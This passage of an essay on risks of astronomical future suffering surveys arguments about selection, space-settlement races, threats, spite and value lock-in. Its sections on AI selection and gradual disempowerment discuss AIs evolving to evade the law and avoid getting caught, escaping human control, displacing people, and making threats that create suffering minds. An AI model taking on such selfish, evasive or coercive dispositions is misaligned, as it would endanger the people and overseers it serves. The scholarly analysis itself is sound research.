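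This is consistent with his longer-term prediction, and with Assadi's suggestion that our present freedom from selection may be temporary. But Hanson judges a culture largely by whether it helps its members survive and spread. Some of what he would call drift may come from people reflecting on their values. People who came to care about farm animals didn't do so to have more descendants, and someone who wants less suffering can welcome the change even if it has no survival value.

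### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal rates of spread. AI systems could meet all three, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well.

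Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

He doubts that the usual sources of kindness would protect humans. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but advanced AIs might gain nothing from our help. Animals also help relatives. A gene for helping siblings can spread if the help benefits the sibling more than twice as much as it harms the helper, because a full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the same gene. AIs are not related to us in this way. Groups that cooperate can also beat groups that don't, but a group of only AIs might do better than one that included people.

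Most of this concerns danger to humans. Hendrycks adds that unchecked evolution would be bad for the AIs too, since arms races cause suffering and waste resources, often without leaving anyone better off.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dogs also meet them, but breeders have selected dogs partly for friendliness. People who choose which AIs to copy could likewise favour obedience, and they can foresee some effects of a change before making it, whereas natural selection has no foresight. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they escaped human control and reproduced on their own. According to Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels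 similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, and warn that evolving AIs could become dangerous well before they reach human-level intelligence.

This is a good reply to concerns about humans, but it does little to address the risk to AIs. Broiler chickens are thoroughly domesticated, and breeders used their full control over which birds reproduced to select for growth, even though this harmed the birds' legs. If AIs can feel, selecting them for obedience might likewise produce workers who are safe for their owners but miserable.

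Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that present AI systems have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, which would make them dangerous, and that they can't suffer. In living things, he says, values come from the need to keep a fragile body going. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, correcting a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. AI systems based on language models have no such values, in his view, because they produce answers for people and have no body to protect.

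If Heylighen is right, selecting such systems for usefulness wouldn't produce suffering. His argument is less reassuring about emulations, which would copy a brain along with its fears and desires. It also may not fully apply to AIs that had to compete for computers and electricity to keep running, because they might come to need something like the drives he finds in animals.

### When culture no longer needs people

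AI could also change which values survive among humans. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles, these institutions would have much less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content, even if no AI tried to seize power.

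Their account of culture is the part most relevant to value drift. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so although a harmful belief could last a long time, one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with natural selection, which often supports animals' welfare indirectly because an animal usually has to be well fed and free of severe distress to reproduce. If AIs could create ideas and pass them on to each other, an ideology could survive no matter how much it harmed people, so the worst possible ideologies could do more harm than before.

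Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be difficult to stop this through laws or a change in attitudes, because each system affects the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that money on influencing politics and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the only feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes the problem worse, and that they leave out how people organise and fight back. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and this conflict could speed up, redirect or reverse the technology's adoption. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that it might fail, and Jedlička's objection doesn't show that it would succeed.

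*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends the argument by treating culture as where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If AI first changed what people cared about, they might not even want to resist, and voters might approve of laws that made them still more dependent on AI.

People may keep some leverage as long as AIs need them. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI lineages that face breakdowns and other shared risks could benefit from treating people well, provided humans repair or restore the well-behaved ones first. Humans would have to keep directing their help to those lineages, so dependence alone wouldn't be enough. An AI population that could maintain itself might keep growing while the human population shrank.

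### The case for cooperation

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that selection often favours cooperation over ruthlessness, especially where extra resources bring less and less benefit. In one of his examples, a forager who finds more food than she can use shares it with a partner who has found none, and who later does the same for her. Foragers who don't share get no such help and die in their first bad spell.

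The advantage of sharing can be very large. Suppose each forager has a 10 per cent chance of finding nothing in any week, one successful trip feeds two people, and a week without food is fatal. A forager alone has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a year, while two who share have a 59 per cent chance if their luck is independent.

Vallstrom expects people to cooperate more as they become richer and safer, because they then lose little by giving something away. He cites evidence that people have become less violent and less prejudiced over time, and that rich people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But he also cites experiments in which one person divides money and the other has no say, where people offer a smaller share when the total is larger. He expects advanced AIs to face the same pressure to cooperate, and suggests that they may see little point in settling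 whole galaxies.

Diminishing returns from resources are less plausible for a mind that wants as many copies of itself as possible than for a being with limited appetites, because twice the energy can run twice as many copies. If Hanson is right that selection favors such minds, the winners would value the thousandth star about as much as the first.

Cooperation also tends to include only those who have something to offer or can refuse to take part. The companies that breed, feed and slaughter chickens cooperate well with one another. A peaceful civilisation of cooperating AIs could treat its digital workers the way these companies treat chickens, particularly if the workers couldn't leave.

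### From indifference to suffering

Even if competition eliminated concern for suffering, suffering wouldn't necessarily follow. Bostrom's best-known example of an indifferent mind is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People might suffer a great deal while it took over, but paperclips can't suffer. Similarly, rulers indifferent to others' feelings could run a galaxy with machines that felt nothing, or with workers who enjoyed their jobs.

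Selection works against concern for suffering only where that concern is a competitive disadvantage. If causing distress lets indifferent firms grow 1 percentage point faster per year than kind ones, the size of kind firms relative to indifferent ones halves about every 69 years. Competition therefore removes concern fastest where causing suffering is most profitable, so concern would disappear in the same cases where the suffering occurs.

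Concern could also disappear by chance, or because kind people give away money that their rivals invest. In either case, its disappearance would be no evidence about whether suffering was useful.

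## The race to settle space

Writers on s-risks give space settlement special attention because it would greatly increase the number of beings who live under whichever values prevail. By Newberry's figures, the Milky Way's starlight could power about a hundred billion times as many digital minds as the Sun's output. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* argues that settlement would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control, for example by spreading wild animals.

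Distance also makes mistakes slow to correct. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, points out that signals cross the Solar System in minutes or hours but take years or decades to reach nearby stars, and millennia to cross a galaxy. If settlers 10,000 light years away began copying distressed workers, the news would take 10,000 years to reach Earth, and a reply would take another 10,000. In the meantime, the practice could spread 2,000 light years further at a tenth of the speed of light.

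### Life at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, built an economic model of settlers who spread from star to star with nobody to enforce property rights. Their probes, which he calls seeds, land at "oases" such as stars, use what they find there to build more seeds, and send those on. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. Technology has stopped improving, and settlers differ in what they want and how they travel. After enough generations, the leading edge contains only settlers who move at the highest average speed that a lineage can keep up. In simplified form, they

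maximise x/T, subject to R(T − x/v) / (C × A) ≥ 1

Here x is the length of a hop, T is the time from one landing to the next, and v is the speed of flight, so T − x/v is how long a colony grows before it launches. R is what the colony gathers in that time, C is what one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive.

Suppose a colony grows for 200 years and then launches 10,000 seeds on a 20-year trip to sites 10 light years away. If one seed in 1,000 survives, the colony has ten daughters, and its lineage advances 10 light years every 220 years. If its resources double every 30 years, it could instead have launched 1,000 seeds after 100 years. Only one would survive on average, but the lineage would advance 10 light years every 120 years, nearly twice as fast. Colonies that launch early therefore lead the frontier, even though they barely replace themselves.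 Hanson concludes that, on average, only one of the seeds sent out by each frontier colony survives.

These settlers would devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a hop, halving the danger per light year raises the chance to one in a million, so one seed that is twice as tough produces as many survivors on average as a million ordinary ones.

Hanson compares what the settlers leave behind to the aftermath of a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth, but they may ignore most starlight and most of the mass of stars, because large projects to collect them yield returns too slowly. Those who fall behind keep chasing the frontier instead of building a lasting civilisation.

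Ten years later, Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gave a livelier picture of the regions behind the frontier. He still expected settlers at the edge to live hard lives with few luxuries, though he thought they could find value and happiness in those lives. But selection works only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, and those few could fill an empty region and hold it, because conquering a developed oasis would take more resources than it yielded. Their way of life would depend on somewhat arbitrary habits inherited from ancestors at the frontier.

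This matters a good deal for s-risks, because most of the volume, and so probably most of the minds, would lie far behind the frontier. The race might determine who owned those regions without forcing the owners to run them cruelly. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

The strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, over which an advantage of 1 per cent per generation compounds to a factor of about 10⁴³. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which needs few generations and limited resources. Over five generations, the same advantage compounds to about 5 per cent.

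In a mailing-list thread, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the programmer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

Ćirković doubts that postbiological civilisations would keep the urge to fill every niche, because natural selection produced that urge. Yet he also argues that a mind that wants to build spaceships would soon crowd out one that wants to make paperclips. This is nearly enough for Hanson's model, which requires some settlers who want to spread and successors who resemble them.

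### Concern for suffering as a handicap

Jim Buhler, who has written a series of essays on which values will control the future, argues that concern for suffering slows a group down in this race. He calls the effect the "upside-focused colonist curse".

He imagines two groups competing for the same region: a humane group that values pleasure and objects to suffering, and a group he calls positive utilitarians, who value pleasure and object to nothing. A group's "disvalue penalty" is how much bad it would cause per unit of good, by its own standards, if it created as much good as it could. If the humane group would cause 3 units of suffering for every 10 units of value, its penalty is 0.3. The positive utilitarians' penalty is zero however much suffering they cause, because they don't count suffering as bad.

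Suppose settling at full speed would create 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and a slower programme would create 90 and 5. The humane group values full speed at 70 and the slower programme at 85, so it prefers the slower programme, but its rival prefers full speed.

But the humane group gets its 85 only if something is left to settle. If the rival would take everything first, the humane group does better by racing too, and has even more reason to race if the rival would treat the region's inhabitants worse. So the curse could work by eliminating careful settlers or by giving them a reason to stop being careful. A group with a penalty above 1 would rather not settle at all, unless it expected to displace a worse group.

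Humane settlers could instead join the other group and press for caution from inside. Buhler expects they would slow the project and the others would gradually push them out, leaving only those who didn't press very hard.

### The price of a pause

How much territory a civilisation loses by being cautious depends on its rivals. Suppose a civilisation with no rivals spends 100 years working out how to avoid causing suffering, then expands in every direction at half the speed of light. The volume it reaches grows with the cube of time, so after a billion years the delay has reduced that volume by a fraction of about 3 × 100/10⁹, or one part in three million.

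If a rival leaves the same star at the same speed but doesn't pause, its front stays 50 light years ahead forever. The careful civilisation then never gets a star, provided that the first to arrive at each one keeps it.

If the two start from different places, the result lies in between. Let D be the distance between them in light years, d the pause in years, and v their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the careful civilisation's share of distant territory is

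½ × (1 − vd/D)

until vd reaches D, after which it gets nothing. With rivals 10 light years apart, a pause of 10 years cuts its share from a half to a quarter, and a pause of 20 years cuts it to zero. With rivals a million light years apart, a pause of 100 years costs it one part in 20,000 of its half. A pause is therefore very dangerous with a rival from the same planetary system and almost harmless with distant aliens.

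Better technology can also make up for a late start. If the century of waiting lets the careful civilisation travel at 51 per cent of the speed of light instead of 50, it overtakes its rival after 5,100 years, about 2,550 light years out and still well inside the galaxy.

### What can wait

Shulman argued in 2012 that settlers who want to spread happiness would be almost exactly as competitive as settlers who only want to spread. He imagined a race between "Eudaimonians", who turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives, and "Locusts", who care only about expanding. As in Christiano's patience argument, the Eudaimonians can delay creating happy lives and travel as fast as possible until they reach the most distant galaxies within range.

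The only extra cargo is instructions for what to do at the end. A probe would already need a vast store of data for navigation and construction, and Shulman guesses that the instructions might increase that data by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which is trivial compared with the effects of stray meteorites or uneven distances between stars. Even that delay would eventually decide the race over an unlimited distance, but the expansion of the universe keeps most galaxies out of reach. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions from mutating on the way.

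A commenter on Shulman's essay replied that the strategy requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

This argument is convincing for happiness, which settlers can postpone, but nothing they do after the race can undo suffering that happens during it. Buhler gives several reasons why settlers who care about suffering could not leave all their concerns until after the race, though some of these reasons are much better than others.

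His best example is possible suffering in the programs that steer probes or run colonies. If these programs could feel distress, designers would have to deal with it before launch. Since nearly all of Hanson's seeds fail, a seed that felt its own failure might have a life as bad as those of the many animals that die young. Shulman points out that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so this suffering might be small compared with the suffering that could occur once settlers start using the energy of whole stars. Preventing it would put settlers at a lasting disadvantage only if programs that could suffer worked better than those that couldn't.

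Buhler also rightly says that humane settlers would have to prepare for conflict before they met an opponent, but they could do much of the thinking after launch if the probes obeyed later orders. An order sent at the speed of light a century after launch would take 100 years to reach a probe travelling at half that speed. It would take 9,900 years to reach one travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light, so the fastest settlers would have to do more of their thinking before launch.

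If probes obey orders sent after launch, anyone who can forge those orders could also redirect the probes. Buhler thinks humane settlers have more to lose from such interference, or from an error in a probe's goals, because a probe designed to create happy minds is more likely to end up creating miserable ones than a probe designed to build spaceships. Guarding against this requires testing, which may delay the settlers only once, before launch, but even that could be fatal if they have a rival at the same star.

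His remaining reasons concern attitudes. People who care most about suffering tend to doubt that anyone should settle space, and some think causing suffering is worse than failing to prevent it. Their doubts about settling space could change, but the objection to causing suffering is harder to overcome, since someone who refuses to cause suffering won't join the race merely because her rivals would cause more.

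So the curse seems serious for rivals who leave the same planetary system with equally good technology, but fairly weak otherwise. Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how strong it is.

### Wildlife on other planets

Settlers could also spread suffering by spreading animals. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) considers terraforming (making a planet fit for life from Earth), directed panspermia (deliberately seeding lifeless planets with microbes) and virtual ecosystems.

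Seeding other planets with life wouldn't require settlers. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, describes a proposal to send one-kilogram containers of freeze-dried bacterial spores that could survive millions of years in flight. Genetic changes might speed up evolution on the target planet about a thousandfold.

Even so, the number of animals would be small compared with the number of possible digital minds. A calculation reported by Centauri Dreams implies about 300 million potentially habitable planets per galaxy. If each of those planets in the Milky Way held 10¹⁹ insects, a common estimate for Earth, the galaxy would have 3 × 10²⁷ insects on them. Newberry's 10³⁴ digital minds would outnumber these insects by about three million to one, and larger animals would be far rarer than insects.

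Wildlife could still matter if digital minds can't feel, or if nearly all of them live well. It could also matter if people build very few of them, but on Newberry's assumptions, running as many digital minds as there were insects would take only about three billionths of the galaxy's starlight. Or civilisation might die out after sending the containers, leaving biospheres that needed nobody to maintain them. This case is probably the most worrying, because seeding could be cheap enough to begin long before anyone could settle another star.

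Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a moratorium on directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term results. They worry that seeding may be irreversible and could create astronomical suffering if sentient life evolved. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg adds that people can't wait too long, because they are under "cosmic time pressure". According to a calculation in Centauri Dreams, the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year out of reach. A century's delay would therefore lose about 300 of the roughly eight billion galaxies in Newberry's estimate, or one in 27 million, which seems a very small loss in exchange for better answers.

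The article in Centauri Dreams is sceptical of the worry, since all life involves suffering and people still choose to live. But they are choosing for themselves. The philosopher Gary O'Brien argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that nobody could fulfil those duties on a seeded planet. This objection could hold even if most of the animals enjoyed their lives. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, thinks the answer depends on which theory of value is correct and whether life is already common in our part of the universe.

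### The case for staying home

The philosopher Émile Torres opposes settling space in general. *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) concludes that settlement could raise the probability of human extinction. In a longer paper from the same year, Torres argues that peace among settled worlds would require some common authority, which Torres thinks impossible. The settlers would evolve into different species, distance would prevent them from sharing institutions, and their weapons would make deterrence unreliable. Torres writes of colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better".

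In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher argues that this shows at most that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war. He says that if a barely plausible disaster were enough reason to forbid an activity, we would have to forbid many ordinary ones. He also expects isolation to reduce conflict, because people have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing.

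Ćirković objects that new technology would also make people on Earth more diverse. If diversity inevitably leads to war, Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity on Earth too, a conclusion Ćirković finds repugnant. This is a fair criticism of Torres's reasoning about diversity, but someone could still oppose space settlement for other reasons, such as the number of beings it would put at risk.

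He adds that if humans don't settle the galaxy, another intelligent species may, and it may inflict more suffering. Buhler's argument weakens this reply, because if the race favours indifference to suffering, the humans who did best in it might be no kinder than the aliens. But the argument doesn't show that the two would be equally bad, since competition may be too weak to erase every difference between them.

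If everyone follows Torres's advice to delay settling space, the loss is tiny, but if only cautious groups delay, the least cautious ones settle the galaxy. The advice would therefore work only with something like the world government or strong coordination that Assadi discusses.

### Rules for claiming stars

An agreement about ownership could remove much of the pressure to hurry. If a treaty gave each of two groups half the galaxy, no matter when they arrived, either group could wait a century and lose about as little as a civilisation with no rivals would.

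Enforcing the treaty would be difficult. In the 1998 mailing-list thread, Hanson noted that anyone who slipped ahead of the permitted frontier would already be moving at nearly the highest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area, which suggests that they would have to travel with the settlers from the start.

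Hanson thinks the crucial period for coordination begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing fast, a richer and better-equipped expedition can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, that threat fades, and settlers far enough ahead can ignore whatever the people behind them decide.

Little existing law governs the settlement of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory there, but governments disagree about what private firms may own, and the treaty has no rules for dividing up other stars. In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) calls for work on governing settlement, but says there has been almost no progress on space governance in recent decades and doubts that rules will come in time.

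The moratorium that Sandberg and Soryl proposed in 2025 is much narrower. It concerns seeding planets with life and would not settle who may claim stars or their energy. It might also be harder to enforce than a ban on large-scale settlement. A major settlement programme would probably require an enormous, visible effort, whereas a one-kilogram container of spores could leave the Solar System aboard an ordinary scientific probe.

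## Conflict, threats and the selection of spite

When rivals compete for stars or customers, the suffering they cause is a by-product, and they would usually prefer to avoid it. But in a conflict, one side may gain from the other's suffering. A hostage's pain is useful to a kidnapper only because the family will pay to stop it.

### Why rational parties fight

In Assadi's example, two countries that agreed on the odds of a war could split the territory and avoid the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the range of possible deals with two players who have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

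In general, suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share of the prize is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, if necessary by paying each other or drawing lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts.

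He finds two main reasons why rational parties might still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has a reason to hide or exaggerate. If both players are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

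The other reason is that a party may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

Shifts in power create the same difficulty. Suppose two civilisations dispute a star that yields 1 unit of energy a year, and each values a year's energy at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so that owning the star forever is worth 10. The older civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 20 per cent chance from next year on. Each side loses 1 unit if they fight, so war now is worth 7 to the older civilisation. If it waits, the younger one can give it all of this year's energy, but will then give it only 0.1 units a year, which is enough to prevent a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to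 the older civilisation. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave it 0.75 units a year, but nobody can make the younger one keep to it. The older one therefore attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build AI far more capable than humans, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk has worked with DiGiovanni and others on conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni argues that the known causes of war between rational humans would also apply to these systems, as far as game theory describes their behaviour. Greater intelligence might help the systems estimate each other's strength, but it wouldn't solve the gunslingers' problem, because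 the gunslingers already understand each other perfectly.

### Threats

A war over stars needn't involve much suffering, because machines that feel nothing could do the fighting. Threats are more worrying. A party that can't easily take what it wants can threaten something the other side cares about. If the other side cares about suffering wherever it occurs, the party could threaten to create minds that suffer. A rival that didn't care would ignore this threat, so the same compassion that protects digital workers from their owners can also give an enemy a reason to make digital minds suffer.

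Carrying out a threat after the target has refused usually gains nothing in that dispute, but a party might do it anyway for its reputation. Fearon notes that small groups sometimes fight wars they expect to lose so that others will learn they are hard to subdue. Similarly, carrying out one threat may persuade the next target to give in.

The target may also refuse because it thinks the threat is a bluff. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders dismissed such warnings as bluster, since Russia had a reason to sound determined whether or not it was. Words alone are rarely convincing, so a determined party may have to do something risky, such as mobilising troops, to show that it is serious.

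Parties can also commit themselves in advance. One party might build a system that carries out its threat automatically, expecting the target to learn of it and yield. If the target has already committed itself never to yield, the threatened harm happens even though neither side wanted it.

Threats may be especially dangerous when carrying them out takes few resources. Suppose a threatener gains 100 units of resources if the target yields, and uses up 5 carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Someone who always carries out refused threats gains overall as long as more than one target in 21 yields, so nearly all the threats could end in harm. If no target ever yields, making threats only loses resources. A firm policy of refusal can therefore protect a group, but only if potential threateners know about it and believe it before they commit themselves to carrying out threats.

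### When harming a rival pays

Competition might also produce parties that want to harm others for its own sake. Selection depends on relative success, so a competitor can gain ground by making its rivals worse off. Suppose n competitors start out equal, and one of them gives up c to make one of its n − 1 rivals lose d. The rivals' average falls by d/(n − 1), while the attacker's own total falls by c. The attacker therefore gains on the average if

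c < d/(n − 1)

If there are three competitors and the victim loses 10, the attack is worthwhile as long as the attacker loses less than 5. With 1,000 competitors, it is worthwhile only if the attacker loses less than about 0.01, because one rival's loss hardly changes the average. So spite is advantageous when there are few rivals, as there would be if a handful of states or AI systems controlled most resources.

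Even then, a competitor gains more if someone else harms the rival. If three competitors have 100 each and one spends 4 to make another lose 10, the attacker ends up with 96, the victim with 90 and the bystander with 100. The attacker's share of the total rises from 33.3 to 33.6 per cent, but the bystander's rises to 35 per cent.

Large populations don't always prevent spite. A thousand settlements might each compete with only two neighbours, which makes n effectively three. If a single act makes every rival lose d, their average falls by d however many there are, so the actor gains relative to them whenever c is less than d.

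This calculation measures losses of resources or offspring, not increases in pain. An attacker could gain as much from destroying an empty factory as from tormenting the people who worked there. The condition shows when selection favours harming rivals, but it doesn't explain why the harm would take the form of suffering.

### A reputation for vindictiveness

A harmful disposition can also spread because rivals know about it and give way. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, studied a game in which player i chooses a level of activity aᵢ and earns

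aᵢ(m + κaⱼ − aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the other player's activity, m is a positive constant, and κ is negative if each player's activity hurts the other and positive if it helps. Players may also care about each other's earnings, and each knows how much the other cares. Selection then favours players who give the other's earnings a weight of κ/(2 − κ) and their own a weight of 1.

With m = 12 and κ = −1, the players could be two firms that make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their combined output. The favoured weight is −1/3, so a spiteful firm tries to maximise its own profit minus a third of its rival's.

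| Firms | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One spiteful, one selfish | 4.8 and 3.6 | 17.3 and 13.0 |
| Both spiteful | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 13.5 |

The spiteful firm produces more than a selfish one would, partly because this lowers the price its rival gets. The selfish rival knows this and cuts its output, which leaves the spiteful firm with a higher profit than if it had been selfish. When both firms are spiteful, each earns less than if both were selfish, but either would earn even less if it alone became selfish. If κ were positive, the same reasoning would favour altruism.

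This spite is fairly mild. κ can't go below −2 in the model, so the favoured weight is never below −1/2, and no player would give up more than half a unit to make its rival lose one.

The result also requires each player to know what the other wants. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) found that only selfish preferences are stable when players have incomplete information. If a rival doesn't know that a firm is spiteful, it won't back down, so the firm gains nothing from its spite.

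A rival could also know about the spite and refuse to react. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022), DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added players who take the same action against every opponent. Against a firm that always makes 4 units, the spiteful firm in the example earns about 15.6, while a selfish one would earn 16. With such players in the population, neither spite nor altruism is the only stable outcome. If working out how to respond to each opponent takes even a little effort, the only stable strategy in a single game is to take the selfish action every time.

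When players face several kinds of contest, a player with fixed actions has to learn a separate action for each, whereas one general attitude towards others can guide it in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two games, a helpful one with a positive κ and a harmful one with a negative κ. When learning extra actions carried a large enough penalty, players evolved to care about their opponents' earnings. An equal mix of games with κ at 0.5 and −0.5 produced altruism. When the helpful game was weak (κ = 0.05) and the harmful one strong (κ = −0.75), spite evolved even if players met the harmful game only about a tenth of the time.

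DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for learning an extra action at roughly the lowest level that made such attitudes stable, and they acknowledge that it might look unrealistically high. Their simulations show how spite could evolve, but not how often it would. They suggest that AI systems trained together might acquire similar preferences if their training fits the model's assumptions. They also cite Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), who showed that selection can favour altruism or spite in a much wider class of games.

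Some theorists have argued that a spiteful population couldn't last, because newcomers could act spitefully towards everyone else while cooperating with one another. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that this strategy is more complicated, and the added effort could keep it from spreading. They show this for a population that always takes the selfish action in a single game, but only conjecture that something similar holds across several games.

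None of these models includes pain, but vindictive people want to inflict it. DiGiovanni points out that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Since this attitude appears throughout history, he doubts it is a fluke and expects it to persist unless people argue against it. Baumann adds that wars tend to strengthen hatred and the desire for revenge, so a conflict that began over territory could leave people wanting their enemies to suffer.

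### What holds conflict back

Parties who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to behave well. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) argues that selfish learning is unstable when interactions repeat, and points to preferences for fairness and for a high joint payoff. Even a willingness to harm others can support cooperation. In the model in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), harsher punishment of those who don't cooperate makes cooperative players more common and raises the average payoff. But repetition offers no protection when the first betrayal is fatal, because the victim can't retaliate.

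Commitments that others can check would deal with that problem more directly. Joint inspectors of the kind Shulman describes could help, and Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength. But rivals who can verify promises to keep the peace can also verify threats of revenge, and Possajennikov's results suggest that vindictiveness is an advantage only when others can see it. More openness would probably prevent many wars that start from misjudgement, but it could also make threats more effective.

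Conflict also harms everyone involved. If the cost of fighting in Fearon's example were $40 instead of $20, each player would accept any share above $10, so many more settlements would be possible. DiGiovanni likewise says that AIs would have an incentive to avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off. This incentive exists only if those who decide whether to fight bear the losses. Fearon deliberately leaves out wars in which leaders take the gains and soldiers or citizens bear the losses, though he thinks such wars matter a great deal in practice. Digital minds created to suffer as part of a threat would be in the soldiers' position, because their pain wouldn't count as a loss to their maker unless their maker cared about them.

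Preventing such conflicts may be easier to make progress on than giving an AI exactly the right goals. DiGiovanni suggests that it might be enough to steer an AI's preferences roughly, for instance away from vengefulness.

Deliberate suffering is probably less likely than the unintended kind, because most parties have other goals, and DiGiovanni considers it an unlikely aim for any given agent. Baumann leaves open which kind of s-risk is more likely or more severe, but deliberate suffering could well be worse if it occurred. The owner of the distressed accountants wants only as much distress as makes them work faster, and would get rid of any pain that interfered with the books. A party making a threat, however, has a reason to look for the most intense suffering it can produce, because the threat is more persuasive the worse the harm would be. If deliberate suffering were 100 times less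 likely than unintended suffering but 1,000 times as bad, it would account for ten times as much expected suffering. How bad it was would also depend on how long it lasted. A party that had carried out its threat would have less reason than an employer to keep the suffering going, unless its reputation or an earlier commitment required it.

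## How a bad state could last

Many cruel practices have ended because rulers died, subjects rebelled, inventions changed what was profitable, or foreigners invaded. Most of these would have to stop happening for suffering to fill much of a very long future.

### What lock-in means

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in their essay *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than humans can.) They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of the powerful. All powerful actors then hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

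The feature doesn't have to appear at once or stay the same. Suppose two countries compete to dominate the world, and only one of them cares about digital minds. Which one wins could largely settle how most minds live a million years later, even if the winner changes its laws many times.

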